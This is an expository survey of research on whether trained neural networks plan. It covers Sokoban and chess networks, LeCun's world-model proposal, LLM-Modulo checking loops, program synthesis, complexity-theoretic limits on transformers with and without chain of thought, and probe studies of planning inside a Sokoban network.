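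In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on 900,000 levels, each a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes. The network had no planner to imitate, no search procedure and no separate world model. It learned by trial and error, gaining 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and losing 1 for each box taken off a target and a small amount for every step. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it feeds its internal state back into itself. For each move, it runs the same stack of three layers three times, then carries the result over to the next move as memory.

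After a billion steps of practice, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. An ordinary deep network solved 96%, despite having about 25 times as many parameters. Three networks with planning structure built in, such as a small search tree, solved between 56% and 84%, although the best of them had reached 90% in its designers' own tests. For this puzzle, letting the network find its own method worked better than building one in.

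The researchers then held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, so that the trained network kept computing while the board stayed the same. Performance improved by about 5% on levels that a smaller network had failed ten times in a row. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms the effect in another network of the same design. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) adds that waiting helps most on levels with long solutions. On some levels, six steps of waiting stopped the network from pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

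A lookup table couldn't benefit in this way. It stores one answer for each situation, and the board doesn't change during the wait, so it would return the same answer after ten steps as after none. A table could also take the network's memory as an input and write a new memory each time, but repeated lookups of that kind are already a procedure. By the strict definition, the waiting network does more than pattern recognition, because its number of computing steps is no longer fixed. The chess networks absorbed the results of a search into one pass, or one pass for each legal move, whereas the Sokoban network learned its own procedure, and the only loop its designers provided was one that ran the network again.

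The network also handled somewhat larger problems than it had been trained on. With seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by only 3.5%, while a smaller version's fell by 18.5%. If networks of every size had failed, that would have counted against the absorption view. But the test was modest, because the grid stayed the same size. On the hardest levels, a tree search guided by a small network still solved more than a larger network did, 94% against 80%, though it took ten hours rather than under 48 minutes.

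Over a billion steps of trial and error, the network learned from the results of its own actions. Nothing compared whole sequences of actions before it moved, so a critic who called this training a search would be stretching the word. The more serious limits are that the network saw the entire board, earned a point for each box along the way, and could ruin any number of levels while learning. Guez and colleagues left open whether the approach would work in environments as complex as the real world.

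### What behaviour can't settle

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by a system's behaviour. They looked for a system that copes with new situations, learns from fairly little data and improves with more time to compute, and they asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that emulated a planner almost perfectly. This approach is sensible for someone who only wants to know what such a system can do. *LePlanner* (2026), which compares an amortised controller with a search on four simulated control tasks, makes the related point that the computation used for each decision distinguishes the two kinds of planner when success rates alone don't.

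But the same behaviour can have different causes. A network that finds a winning sacrifice may have represented the moves that follow it, or recognised a type of position in which sacrifices tend to work. The waiting experiment rules out a lookup table, but it doesn't establish that the Sokoban network considers future moves. Each of the network's layers mainly combines information from neighbouring squares, so extra steps might give information about a distant wall time to reach the box it affects. Puzzle scores are also a doubtful guide. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a network on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points in actual play.

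A network's behaviour can also make it look as if it isn't planning when it is. The chess network that switches between two forced mates looks as if it has no plan, but its training labels gave it no reason to prefer the shorter one. Whether a network plans matters in practice, because a system that only recognises positions should fail when they become strange enough, while one that works out consequences has a better chance of coping. Researchers have since examined the internals of both the chess and Sokoban networks to see which they do.

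## The view that planning needs parts that pattern recognition lacks

People who think planning needs a separate capacity doubt that the kind of training that taught a network to solve Sokoban would ever teach one to plan a house move, but they disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun would add a learned world model that works at several levels of detail, Subbarao Kambhampati an outside check on every plan, and François Chollet a search over programs. Steven Byrnes has asked whether neural networks are the wrong kind of system for some of the work.

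### Planning inside a learned world model

Yann LeCun told an audience at Brown University that almost no current AI agent can predict the outcome of its actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on the networks behind modern image recognition and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He has a commercial interest in the argument because his new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build the world models he recommends.

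LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed a system with two ways of acting. In Mode-1, which is pattern recognition in the strict sense, one network turns what the system observes into a state, and a policy turns the state into an action.

In Mode-2, the system begins with a guess at a whole sequence of actions, *a*[0], *a*[1] and so on. A world model predicts the state after each action in turn:

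*s*[*t*+1] = Pred(*s*[*t*], *a*[*t*])

A cost function C gives each predicted state a number, with higher numbers for worse states. The cost of the whole sequence is

F = C(*s*[1]) + C(*s*[2]) + … + C(*s*[T])

The system adjusts the actions to lower F, predicts again, and repeats this until it finds no more improvements. It then carries out only the first action or two, observes what happened, and starts over. The designers fix one part of the cost function, which might cover damage or a low battery, and the other part is a learned value estimate.

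LeCun prefers to adjust the actions by calculating how F would change if each action changed slightly. Suppose a car approaches a bend at 80 km/h, and each unit of braking takes 10 km/h off its speed. The cost is the square of the difference between its speed in the bend and a safe 50 km/h. The planner can work out how hard to brake from predictions alone, without testing any braking on the road. With one unit of braking, the predicted speed is 70 km/h and the cost is 400. The slope of the cost at that point is −400 per unit, so braking harder would reduce the cost sharply. If the planner adds 0.004 units of braking for each point of slope, it arrives at 2.6 units, which gives a predicted speed of 54 km/h and a cost of 16. A second correction gives 2.92 units, 50.8 km/h and a cost of 0.64.

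This method needs a cost that changes smoothly. For either-or choices, such as whether a household hires a van, LeCun falls back on tree search and similar procedures. Mode-2 is also slow and can handle only one task at a time, so he suggests amortising the planning by training the Mode-1 policy to copy Mode-2's results.

All of this resembles MuZero, except that MuZero needed games with a score to train its world model, whereas LeCun wants a model that learns mostly by watching. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that he had failed at this for ten years because he was trying to predict every pixel of a video. If someone balances a pen upright on their hand and lets go, observers can predict that it will fall but not in which direction. A network that has to get every pixel right will waste computation trying to predict the direction.

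His alternative is the *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. It encodes the present scene and a later scene as two lists of numbers and learns to predict the second list from the first. This training alone could produce a useless network that encodes every scene as the same list and so always predicts correctly. JEPA training therefore also favours lists that keep as much information about the scene as possible. He hopes the network will drop only the details it couldn't have predicted.

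LeCun would then stack JEPAs to plan over longer periods. The lower level predicts the next few moments in detail, and the upper level predicts further ahead in coarser terms. A driver can similarly estimate when the car will arrive without being able to predict its exact path for the next half hour. To plan a commute, the upper level picks a few abstract actions, such as getting to the station and catching a train. Each is a condition to be met by a certain time, and the lower level searches for movements that meet it. LeCun called the paper a position paper, and it describes a proposal, not a working system.

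### A proposer and its critics

Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, makes a narrower criticism. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) divide planning into two jobs. The first is knowing which actions exist, what each one requires and what it changes. The second is assembling the actions so that no step spoils another. The researchers grant that large language models (LLMs) are good at the first job, but think the models do the second by retrieving plans similar to ones in their training text. They think this is overlooked because people seldom carry out a model's plan, such as one for a wedding, exactly as written.

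The best evidence for this view comes from a block-stacking puzzle with disguised names for the objects and actions. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary puzzles and less than 5% of the disguised ones, although the logic was identical and the new names make no difference to standard planning software. GPT-4 was also bad at checking answers. In one experiment, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. Letting it criticise and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

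The group's remedy, *LLM-Modulo*, is a loop in which a language model writes a candidate plan and translates it into the formats needed by the checking programs, called critics. Some critics test for hard faults, such as steps in an impossible order or a broken budget. Others, which may also be language models, assess style. If the plan passes every hard critic, the loop returns it. If not, a controller combines the reported faults into a new prompt, and the model tries again. For a house move, a critic might report that the plan schedules handing over the keys on Thursday and cleaning the floors on Friday.

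With this kind of feedback, a language model solved 82% of the ordinary block puzzles within 15 rounds and 70% of a set of delivery problems. It still solved only about 10% of the disguised puzzles, because although the checker was as reliable as before, the model hardly ever proposed a correct plan. A Go program's search depends on its network's first guesses in the same way. The loop also helped only modestly with realistic travel planning, where it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate about sixfold from 0.7%.

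### Searching for a program

Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, describes a trained network as a smooth curve fitted to examples. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he argues that such a curve is good at judging similarity, such as how closely a new beetle resembles earlier examples. He thinks reasoning and planning rely on a different kind of abstraction, which involves finding exactly the same structure in different cases. A network trained to sort five numbers needs a huge number of examples, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained to sort ten, whereas a few lines of code can sort a list of any length. Similarly, a household can apply the rule "for each room, pack what nobody needs this week and label the boxes" to a flat of any size.

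On this view, pattern recognition lacks a way to combine known pieces into a new program on the spot. Chollet proposes *program synthesis*, in which a computer searches through combinations of basic operations until it finds a program that fits a few examples. There are soon too many combinations to try them all, so Chollet expects trained networks to select which ones to try, much as an experienced programmer considers only a handful of approaches.

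His proposal therefore has the same structure as AlphaGo Zero, with learned judgement guiding a search, and he names AlphaGo as a precursor. He also claims that people hard-coded most of AlphaGo's intelligence by writing parts such as the tree search. But AlphaGo Zero's network is strong even without search, which is evidence against this as a general description of such hybrids. Chollet's more distinctive argument is that a planner should search for programs instead of single sequences of moves, since one program with a loop can cover many situations. This may not require a new kind of machine, because language models can write programs and a computer can test them. Kambhampati and colleagues remark that researchers in automated programming already work this way.

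### Whether networks are the wrong kind of machine

Steven Byrnes raised a more basic doubt in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020). (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human intelligence.) He suggested that any given type of network can perform some computations only absurdly inefficiently, and gave Monte Carlo tree search as an example. In principle, a recurrent network can emulate any algorithm. But a network that learned to run a tree search would be using a chip built for parallel arithmetic to imitate a step-by-step computer, then running the search on that imitation. He guessed that this might be a million times less efficient than a search engineers had programmed directly.

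This may not always matter, since the Sokoban network solved most of its puzzles with its own procedure, without having to emulate tree search. A language model that can run code can also avoid the problem by writing the tree search as an ordinary program. Byrnes allowed for combinations like this, and his argument was about networks working alone.

He had a better argument, which was that predicting what a design will do is often simpler than finding a design that does what you want. Someone who knows optics can work out what a given arrangement of lenses will do, but can't say straight away which arrangement would make a better microscope. A system should therefore need less experience to learn forward predictions, and it can then search through them for the answer it wants. This is a good reason to keep a world model and a search even when a policy seems to work without them. A supporter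 of the absorption view can reply that a network could learn the backward answers from many runs of the forward search. Byrnes accepted that people and AlphaZero both do something similar. However, a network trained this way may still fail on questions unlike the ones the search covered.

Byrnes also thought that a transformer's fixed number of layers would prevent it from thinking longer about a hard problem. A single pass does have this limit, but a model can think longer by writing a chain of thought. It is less clear that he was wrong to suspect that transformers would be slow to make new concepts part of their permanent knowledge. He said from the start that his confidence was very low, and in 2023 he warned readers not to assume that he still agreed with the post.

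### How much of the dispute is about the design

LeCun's planner consists of a learned policy, a learned value estimate, a learned world model and a loop that improves a sequence of actions. Kambhampati's consists of a language model, checking programs and a loop. A supporter of the decomposition view could adopt either design unchanged. LeCun even describes training a world model as pattern completion.

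They disagree about how hard the parts are to build. LeCun wrote in 2022 that designing and training world models was arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. If he is right, a loop that fits on a page may be useless for most purposes until somebody builds a good enough world model for it.

The main difficulty is that the model has to be causal, predicting what an action would bring about and not only what usually comes next. A network that watched a thousand house moves could learn that a van usually arrives soon after boxes are stacked in a hallway, and then recommend stacking boxes as a way to get a van. LeCun thinks a system can learn some causes by watching others act and more by acting itself, but he leaves open how much it can learn from watching alone. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, says in IBM's *Tech leaders eye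 world models as link to smarter AI* that building AIs that develop their own world models is realistic, but that nobody yet knows how. According to the headline summary of Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (June 2026), new preprints from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's basic approach but showed that current models were still brittle.

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information to teach a model how the world works. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes. The text used to train a large language model is roughly the same amount of data, but would take a person some 400,000 years to read. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because LeCun's own example of the pen implies that much of what reaches the eye is detail that a good model should discard. Text also has an advantage over silent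 video, because people write down what they did, why, and how it turned out.

Not all of LeCun's allies accept his strongest claim, that language models are completely incapable of predicting the consequences of actions. Kambhampati and colleagues call language models a rich source of approximate models of how things work, provided that people check and correct the results. The disagreement is then about how reliable the predictions are, which matters a great deal when a planner chains many of them together, as MuZero did in unfamiliar mazes.

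Software can check every step of a plan for a block puzzle against the written rules. No such software exists for a house move, so Kambhampati and colleagues want people and language models to write the rules together, once for each kind of task. That would work for a rule such as keeping the keys until the floors are clean, but less well for predicting whether a neighbour will lend the garage. If the rules are wrong, a plan can pass the check and still be wrong.

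A planner may not need a guarantee. AlphaGo Zero's value estimates weren't proven correct, but it searched with them very successfully. People can't check their own plans perfectly either. An imperfect checker may be enough if it catches most of the proposer's mistakes without rejecting the good plans. GPT-4 wasn't such a checker in the colouring experiment, but Kambhampati and colleagues accept that if researchers give up the guarantee, they can, in principle, train language models to check plans.

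### Inventing useful sub-goals

Good sub-goals greatly reduce the number of action sequences a planner has to consider. Suppose moving house takes 20 steps, with three reasonable actions at each. There are then 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences. If the household knows three evenly spaced points it has to pass through, it can plan four stretches of five steps separately and consider only 4 × 3^5, or 972, sequences. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a related point in IBM's article, saying that planning with simple, uniform world models becomes completely intractable.

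The calculation assumes that somebody has already found the right sub-goals. "Empty the kitchen by the 10th" is easy to achieve and easy to check, but it leaves the family without a saucepan for nearly three weeks. A planner can only see this problem by considering how the sub-goal affects the rest of the month, which is work that sub-goals were supposed to avoid. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that many apparent successes of language models come from tasks in which the sub-goals hardly affect one another, or in which a person quietly resolves the conflicts.

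LeCun's design has a place for sub-goals but doesn't fully explain where they come from. The upper level can search over abstract actions once it has learned them, which he hopes will happen through training. He notes that most earlier methods needed people to define these actions in advance. In his system, a module called the *configurator* sets the sub-goals for a given task, but he left open how it could learn to break a complex task into steps the system can achieve. LeCun (2024), a set of lecture slides, still lists hierarchical planning among the things AI lacks.

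The game-playing programs don't fill this gap. The Sokoban network earned points for each box, which in effect gave it its sub-goals. MuZero had no such help in *Montezuma's Revenge* and made no progress.

Language models have made the problem of finding sub-goals less severe. A model can produce a sensible list of the stages of a house move because many people have written such lists. Kambhampati and colleagues say that language models can usefully suggest ways to break up a problem. For familiar tasks, then, finding sub-goals seems to be another learned mapping, as the decomposition view would predict.

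Tasks that nobody has done before are a harder test. An engineer inventing Byrnes's better microscope has no list of stages to copy, and may learn what the stages were only after finishing. A language model could combine sub-goals from related projects. If that usually works, most of the separate-capacity view is wrong. If it usually fails, and generating and checking more suggestions doesn't help, LeCun's unanswered question is still a major obstacle.

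### Which predictions have held up

Kambhampati's claim that language models can't plan by themselves was a fair summary of his tests in 2024, but it has been a poor forecast. His group had also found that prompting models to reason step by step was largely ineffective. Models trained to write long chains of thought now do much better on the same kinds of puzzle without an outside checker. His advice to check plans before acting on them still applies, since even a good planner makes mistakes.

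Chollet's record is mixed. He says language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but without extra reasoning, their scores on the first version of ARC-AGI rose only from 0% to around 10%. This supports his claim that size alone wouldn't be enough. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which does a lot of computing before it answers, scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000. Chollet accepted this as the first sign of genuine "fluid intelligence" in an AI model, but objected that it looked more like brute force than human reasoning.

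The objection about cost no longer holds. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle, and newer models have made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the test. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these models contain anything like Chollet's search over programs. He counts a chain of thought as a kind of search, so he can claim the results confirm that search is needed. The results give less support to his view that the search has to build formal programs. He expects research on guiding such searches to grow over the next 10 to 20 years.

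Most of LeCun's predictions are still open, partly because of how he limits them. He told Gamble that language models work for coding and mathematics, where manipulating symbols is nearly the same as reasoning, so success in those fields doesn't count against him. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) quotes him on what is still missing, including robots that can do what a 10-year-old can do without training and cars that drive themselves everywhere. These don't exist yet, but they are an imperfect test of planning, because a robot with an excellent plan for clearing the table will still fail if it can't grip a plate.

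LeCun said at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI. He also expects the AI industry to recognise the shift away from language models by early 2027, according to a podcast description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

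## How much step-by-step computation planning requires

Byrnes suspected in 2020 that a transformer's fixed number of layers would limit how much step-by-step computation it could do, and computer scientists have since worked out much of what that limit is. If some plans need more computing steps than one pass through the layers provides, no amount of training will let a network find them by pattern recognition alone.

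### Following five objects

Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 2.

| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 1 and 2 | D C E B A |

Each row depends only on the row above it and the next swap. Five cups have 120 possible orders and there are ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. A small network could learn that table from examples and follow a million swaps by using it a million times.

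When a network has to read the whole list of swaps and give the final order in one pass, its number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another, because each layer works on the results of the layer below. A 50-layer network that used one layer per swap could handle at most 50 swaps.

A better method combines swaps before working out where any cup is. Together, the first two swaps above send the cup in position 1 to position 5, 5 to 3, and 3 to 1. The other two send 1 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 to 1. Combining these two results gives the final order in two rounds instead of four. Since a network can combine all the pairs in a round at once, a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on this task and found that they consistently learned a version of this method. Some models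 first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which halves the possible answers, but this sometimes made them much less reliable on long lists.

Twenty rounds is very few for a million swaps, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list. A network with a fixed number of layers will therefore fail on a long enough list, unless a quicker method exists.

### What one pass can compute

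Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Researchers often study networks using circuits, which are made of simple gates that each combine a few inputs or the outputs of earlier gates. A circuit's *depth* is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output. Adding gates side by side makes a circuit larger but not deeper.

The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*². A single gate in these circuits can check whether most of its inputs are on. In the class *NC¹*, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. The grouping method puts the five-cup problem in NC¹. Barrington showed in 1986 that the problem is also *NC¹-complete*, meaning that every problem in NC¹ can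 be converted into it.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming that the number of digits in the network's arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. So a one-pass transformer can follow five cups through any number of swaps only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, which would make the task impossible in one pass, but nobody has proved that they do. Nobody has even proved that any problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time lies outside TC⁰.

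Some tracking problems have a constant-depth solution. A circuit can compute whether a light is on by counting the switch flips, because their order doesn't matter. The order of swaps does matter when tracking three cups, but that problem is also in TC⁰. Nobody knows a similar constant-depth solution for five cups.

Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. Transformers do much of their work in parallel, which makes it practical to train them on a huge scale but reduces their step-by-step power. They expect any design that scales equally well to have similar restrictions. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) examined state-space models, which look like an exception because they seem to keep a running memory as they read. They proved that the common versions are also confined to TC⁰. In their experiments, both state-space models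 and transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew longer, while a recurrent network needed only one. A small change to the state-space design removed the problem, so the limit doesn't apply to neural networks in general.

### Plans that contain the swap problem

To judge a plan, a planner has to work out what state its actions would produce. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) describes each change to the world as an operation, and carrying out several changes in order as combining those operations. Suppose a household plans to rearrange its new flat through a series of swaps, such as exchanging the contents of the bedroom and the study, then those of the study and the hall. If the flat has five rooms, working out where the piano ends up is the five-cup problem.

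Merrill and colleagues proved that following a chess game includes the problem of following the cups. They put a black rook and four black queens side by side on the back row. Any two of these pieces can change places in 12 moves, six by Black and six by White, who only moves a piece back and forth. Anyone can therefore translate a list of swaps into chess moves and ask where the rook ends up. A network that could follow every chess game in one pass could also follow the cups. The proof uses a notation that gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

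A player who can see the board doesn't have to reconstruct the position from the moves. The searchless chess networks receive the current position, and a household can look in the hall for the piano. The limit applies when a planner has to predict the result of a long sequence before acting, or knows the present situation only from a record of past events. A one-pass policy avoids the limit to the extent that it can observe the current state instead of computing it.

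### What a written chain of thought adds

A language model that follows the cups in text can write "C B A D E" after the first swap, then use that line to work out the next one. Each pass then has to handle only one swap, as the 1,200-entry table does. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model use all its layers again to continue from that result.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this idea. If a circuit with *T* gates can solve a problem, a constant-depth transformer can solve it with about *T* steps of chain of thought, by writing down the output of one gate at each step. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the gain from chain of thought depends on the number of steps.

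| Steps allowed for an input of length *n* | Steps if *n* is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | About 10 | At most *L*, the problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | About 1,000 | At least every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the cups |
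| Any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Exactly *P*, the problems a computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

The last row covers a basic form of planning, which is deciding whether a route exists between two places on a map of one-way streets. With about *n*² intermediate steps, a transformer can do this for a map of any size. It can use the same method to determine whether any sequence of actions leads from a starting state to a goal, provided the input lists every state and action. Without intermediate steps, it can't do this in general if another widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true.

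The gains in the last two rows depend on small changes to the standard transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that running a large model so many times may be impractical. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer can simulate any computer program if the chain has no length limit.

Small experiments are consistent with the theory. Li and colleagues trained transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Accuracy was still that low when training supplied the correct intermediate results as labels but the network couldn't read its own intermediate results back. Only networks that could read them back performed well. The benefit therefore came from the additional computation and not just from more informative training.

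In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a trained model loses its chain of written steps. Their four-layer transformers wrote out the running result and solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers erased the chain just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Larger, downloadable reasoning models also fell back to guessing when they received the problem in words and lost their chains. The researchers proved that no training method can prevent this on such a task, because a model that has to answer from filler text or a restated question has only a fixed number of passes left to process the list, however long the list is.

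### Which planning problems fit in a fixed number of layers

The cup problem is about predicting the result of a given plan. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) instead analyzes how transformers and similar networks choose actions. These networks take in the current situation and a goal and output the next action.

One way to find that action is to work backwards. Before handing over the keys, the household has to clean the floors, and before that it has to move the furniture to the van. If it hasn't hired a van, hiring one is the next step. In the simplest cases, a network needs a fixed number of layers for each link in this chain. A fixed-depth network can handle both a small flat and a mansion if the chain is equally long in each, but the network may have to be deeper if the chain grows with the number of objects.

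Mao and colleagues applied this analysis to six standard test problems, each with a single goal. Only Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, had a constant-depth solution. The required depth grew in Blocks World (restacking blocks), Logistics (delivering packages), Rover and Elevator. In Sokoban, both the depth and the number of objects a network had to consider together grew. A planner working on one box has to protect what it has already achieved with the others, and a lack of free space can make these conditions interfere with each other.

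They then trained networks on problems with up to 10 objects or cities and tested them on larger ones. In Assembly3, the network has to pick three matching parts by reasoning back through two links, however many parts there are. In their version of Logistics, it has to find a route between cities, which gets longer as the map grows.

| Task | Layers | Success with 10 | Success with 30 | Success with 50 |
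|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly3 | 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Assembly3 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics | 3, 7 and 11 as the map grows | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding one layer was enough to solve Assembly3 at every size tested, while Logistics needed larger networks for larger maps. In Blocks World, a three-layer network always uncovered a particular block among 50, but it took 15.7 moves on average, compared with 3.5 for a deeper network. The shallow network could succeed without identifying the right stack, because moving top blocks to the table at random eventually uncovers the target. A network that fails to plan deeply may therefore still complete the task, but with more moves than necessary.

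Mao and colleagues proved that networks of certain sizes are sufficient to solve some planning problems, but they didn't prove that smaller networks must fail. They wrote only that fixed-size networks "likely cannot" solve Sokoban in general, and they described shortcuts that let networks of constant depth solve problems in some domains, including Blocks World. The Sokoban network that Guez and colleagues trained isn't a counterexample to the Sokoban claim, because it solved levels on one size of grid and ran its layers repeatedly. Mao and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which is to run the same layer as many times as a problem requires.

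### The general problem is too hard for any planner

A loop can't make every planning problem practical to solve. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyzes how hard it is to tell whether any plan reaches a goal. It uses a simple formal language in which a state is a list of conditions that are either true or false, such as "the van is hired". Each action requires some conditions to hold and changes others.

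The problem is *PSPACE-complete*, even if every action has at most two requirements and two effects. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the input length, however long it takes. "Complete" again means that the problem is as hard as any other in its class. Twenty conditions allow about a million states and fifty allow more than a quadrillion, and a plan may have to pass through an enormous number of them.

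A program can still look for such a plan without storing it. To find out whether the goal is within 1,000 steps, it tries every possible halfway state and checks whether each half can be done in 500 steps or fewer. It splits those halves in the same way, reusing the memory each time. This saves memory but can take impractically long. Nobody is likely to find a method that is fast in every case. Bylander showed how to write each step of any computation with limited memory as an action in a plan, so a fast general planner would solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Most researchers believe that is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

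These results mean that a transformer with a chain of thought of practical length can't solve every planning problem. But neither can AlphaZero's search, LeCun's proposed system or people. Bylander noted that his results apply equally to hierarchical planners, reactive planners and planners that work from past cases. Sub-goals can make particular problems much easier, but no method of choosing sub-goals will make every problem easy.

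Some restricted kinds of planning are easy. In a slightly modified Blocks World, for example, a planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is much harder. Bylander argued that no theory of intelligence can depend on solving intractable problems, because no intelligent creature has the time. People planning a house move are either solving an easier kind of problem or accepting an answer that may be wrong or wasteful.

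### From the proofs to real plans

If the standard conjectures hold, single-pass recognition can't do all planning, which rules out the most extreme version of the absorption view. A more moderate version remains possible, because a trained network that runs in a loop, such as the Sokoban network, doesn't have this limit. The results fit the decomposition view well, since the procedure that single-pass recognition lacks is very short: write down a result, read it back and continue. They give the separate-capacity view little support. More layers or steps wouldn't by themselves supply a causal world model or a way of inventing sub-goals.

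The theorems describe what a network could compute with ideal settings, which training may not find. Merrill and colleagues saw evidence of this gap when they tested transformers on a set of operations that constant-depth circuits can combine. The transformers still needed more layers for longer sequences, either because they can't express a constant-depth solution or because they have trouble learning one. A proof that a chain of thought could carry out any practical algorithm also doesn't show that a model will write the right steps, because that depends on how developers train it.

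Some long tasks may also be well within the limit. If each round of grouping took three layers, a 60-layer network could in principle follow about a million swaps in one pass. Grouping works this well because any sequence of swaps, however long, has the same effect as one of 120 rearrangements. But the effect of several steps in a real plan can depend on the starting state in too many ways to summarize briefly. In that case, a network might need almost as many layers as the plan has steps.

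Most of these results concern the worst case, so a network could fail on a few contrived inputs and handle the rest. The five-object problem is an exception. He and colleagues point out that on long random lists of rearrangements, a constant-depth circuit can do no better than guess (again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ). One reason is that inserting random rearrangements that later cancel out makes a specially hard list look random.

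A random list of rearrangements is still a poor model of a house move, because many of the tasks don't affect one another, the family knows from experience roughly how to order most of the rest, and they can check the state of the flat at any time. These proofs don't measure how much of such a plan the family has to work out one step after another. A deep network may have more layers than it needs for a plan of only twenty steps.

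## What trained networks do inside when they plan

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether a network plans, so they have looked inside it. They can record and change every number the network computes between its input and its output. These numbers, called *activations*, are unlabelled, so the hard part is finding out what they represent.

### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a simple formula that predicts one fact from the activations. Researchers run the network on many examples, record its activations and fit the formula to predict, say, which way a box will move next. If the predictions are accurate on new examples, the activations contain that information. The formula has to be simple because a complex one might compute the answer itself. For the same reason, researchers often fit a second probe to the raw input or to an untrained network's activations and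 check that it does much worse.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network is planning, or even that it uses the information the probe finds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a language model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's output many numbers ahead, although the task needs no plan.

An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change some activations and observe what the network does next. They can set activations to zero (*ablation*), replace them with activations from a different input (*patching*), or add a chosen amount to them (*steering*). A large enough change will disrupt any network, so researchers need to check whether its behaviour changes in the way they predicted.

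### Plans on a Sokoban board

Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a Sokoban-playing network of the kind Guez and colleagues designed. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they call a network a planner if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of an 8-by-8 board. Bush and colleagues fitted probes that read only the numbers for one square. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Both probes did far better than similar probes that read the board itself. Adding the numbers for the eight surrounding squares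 hardly helped, so the network seems to represent each future step or push at the square where it will happen.

When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, they usually saw connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network started on a short route that turned out to be impossible, dropped it and built a longer one. In another, it changed which target it would push a box to. Bush and colleagues could also make the network form and carry out a different plan by changing its activations.

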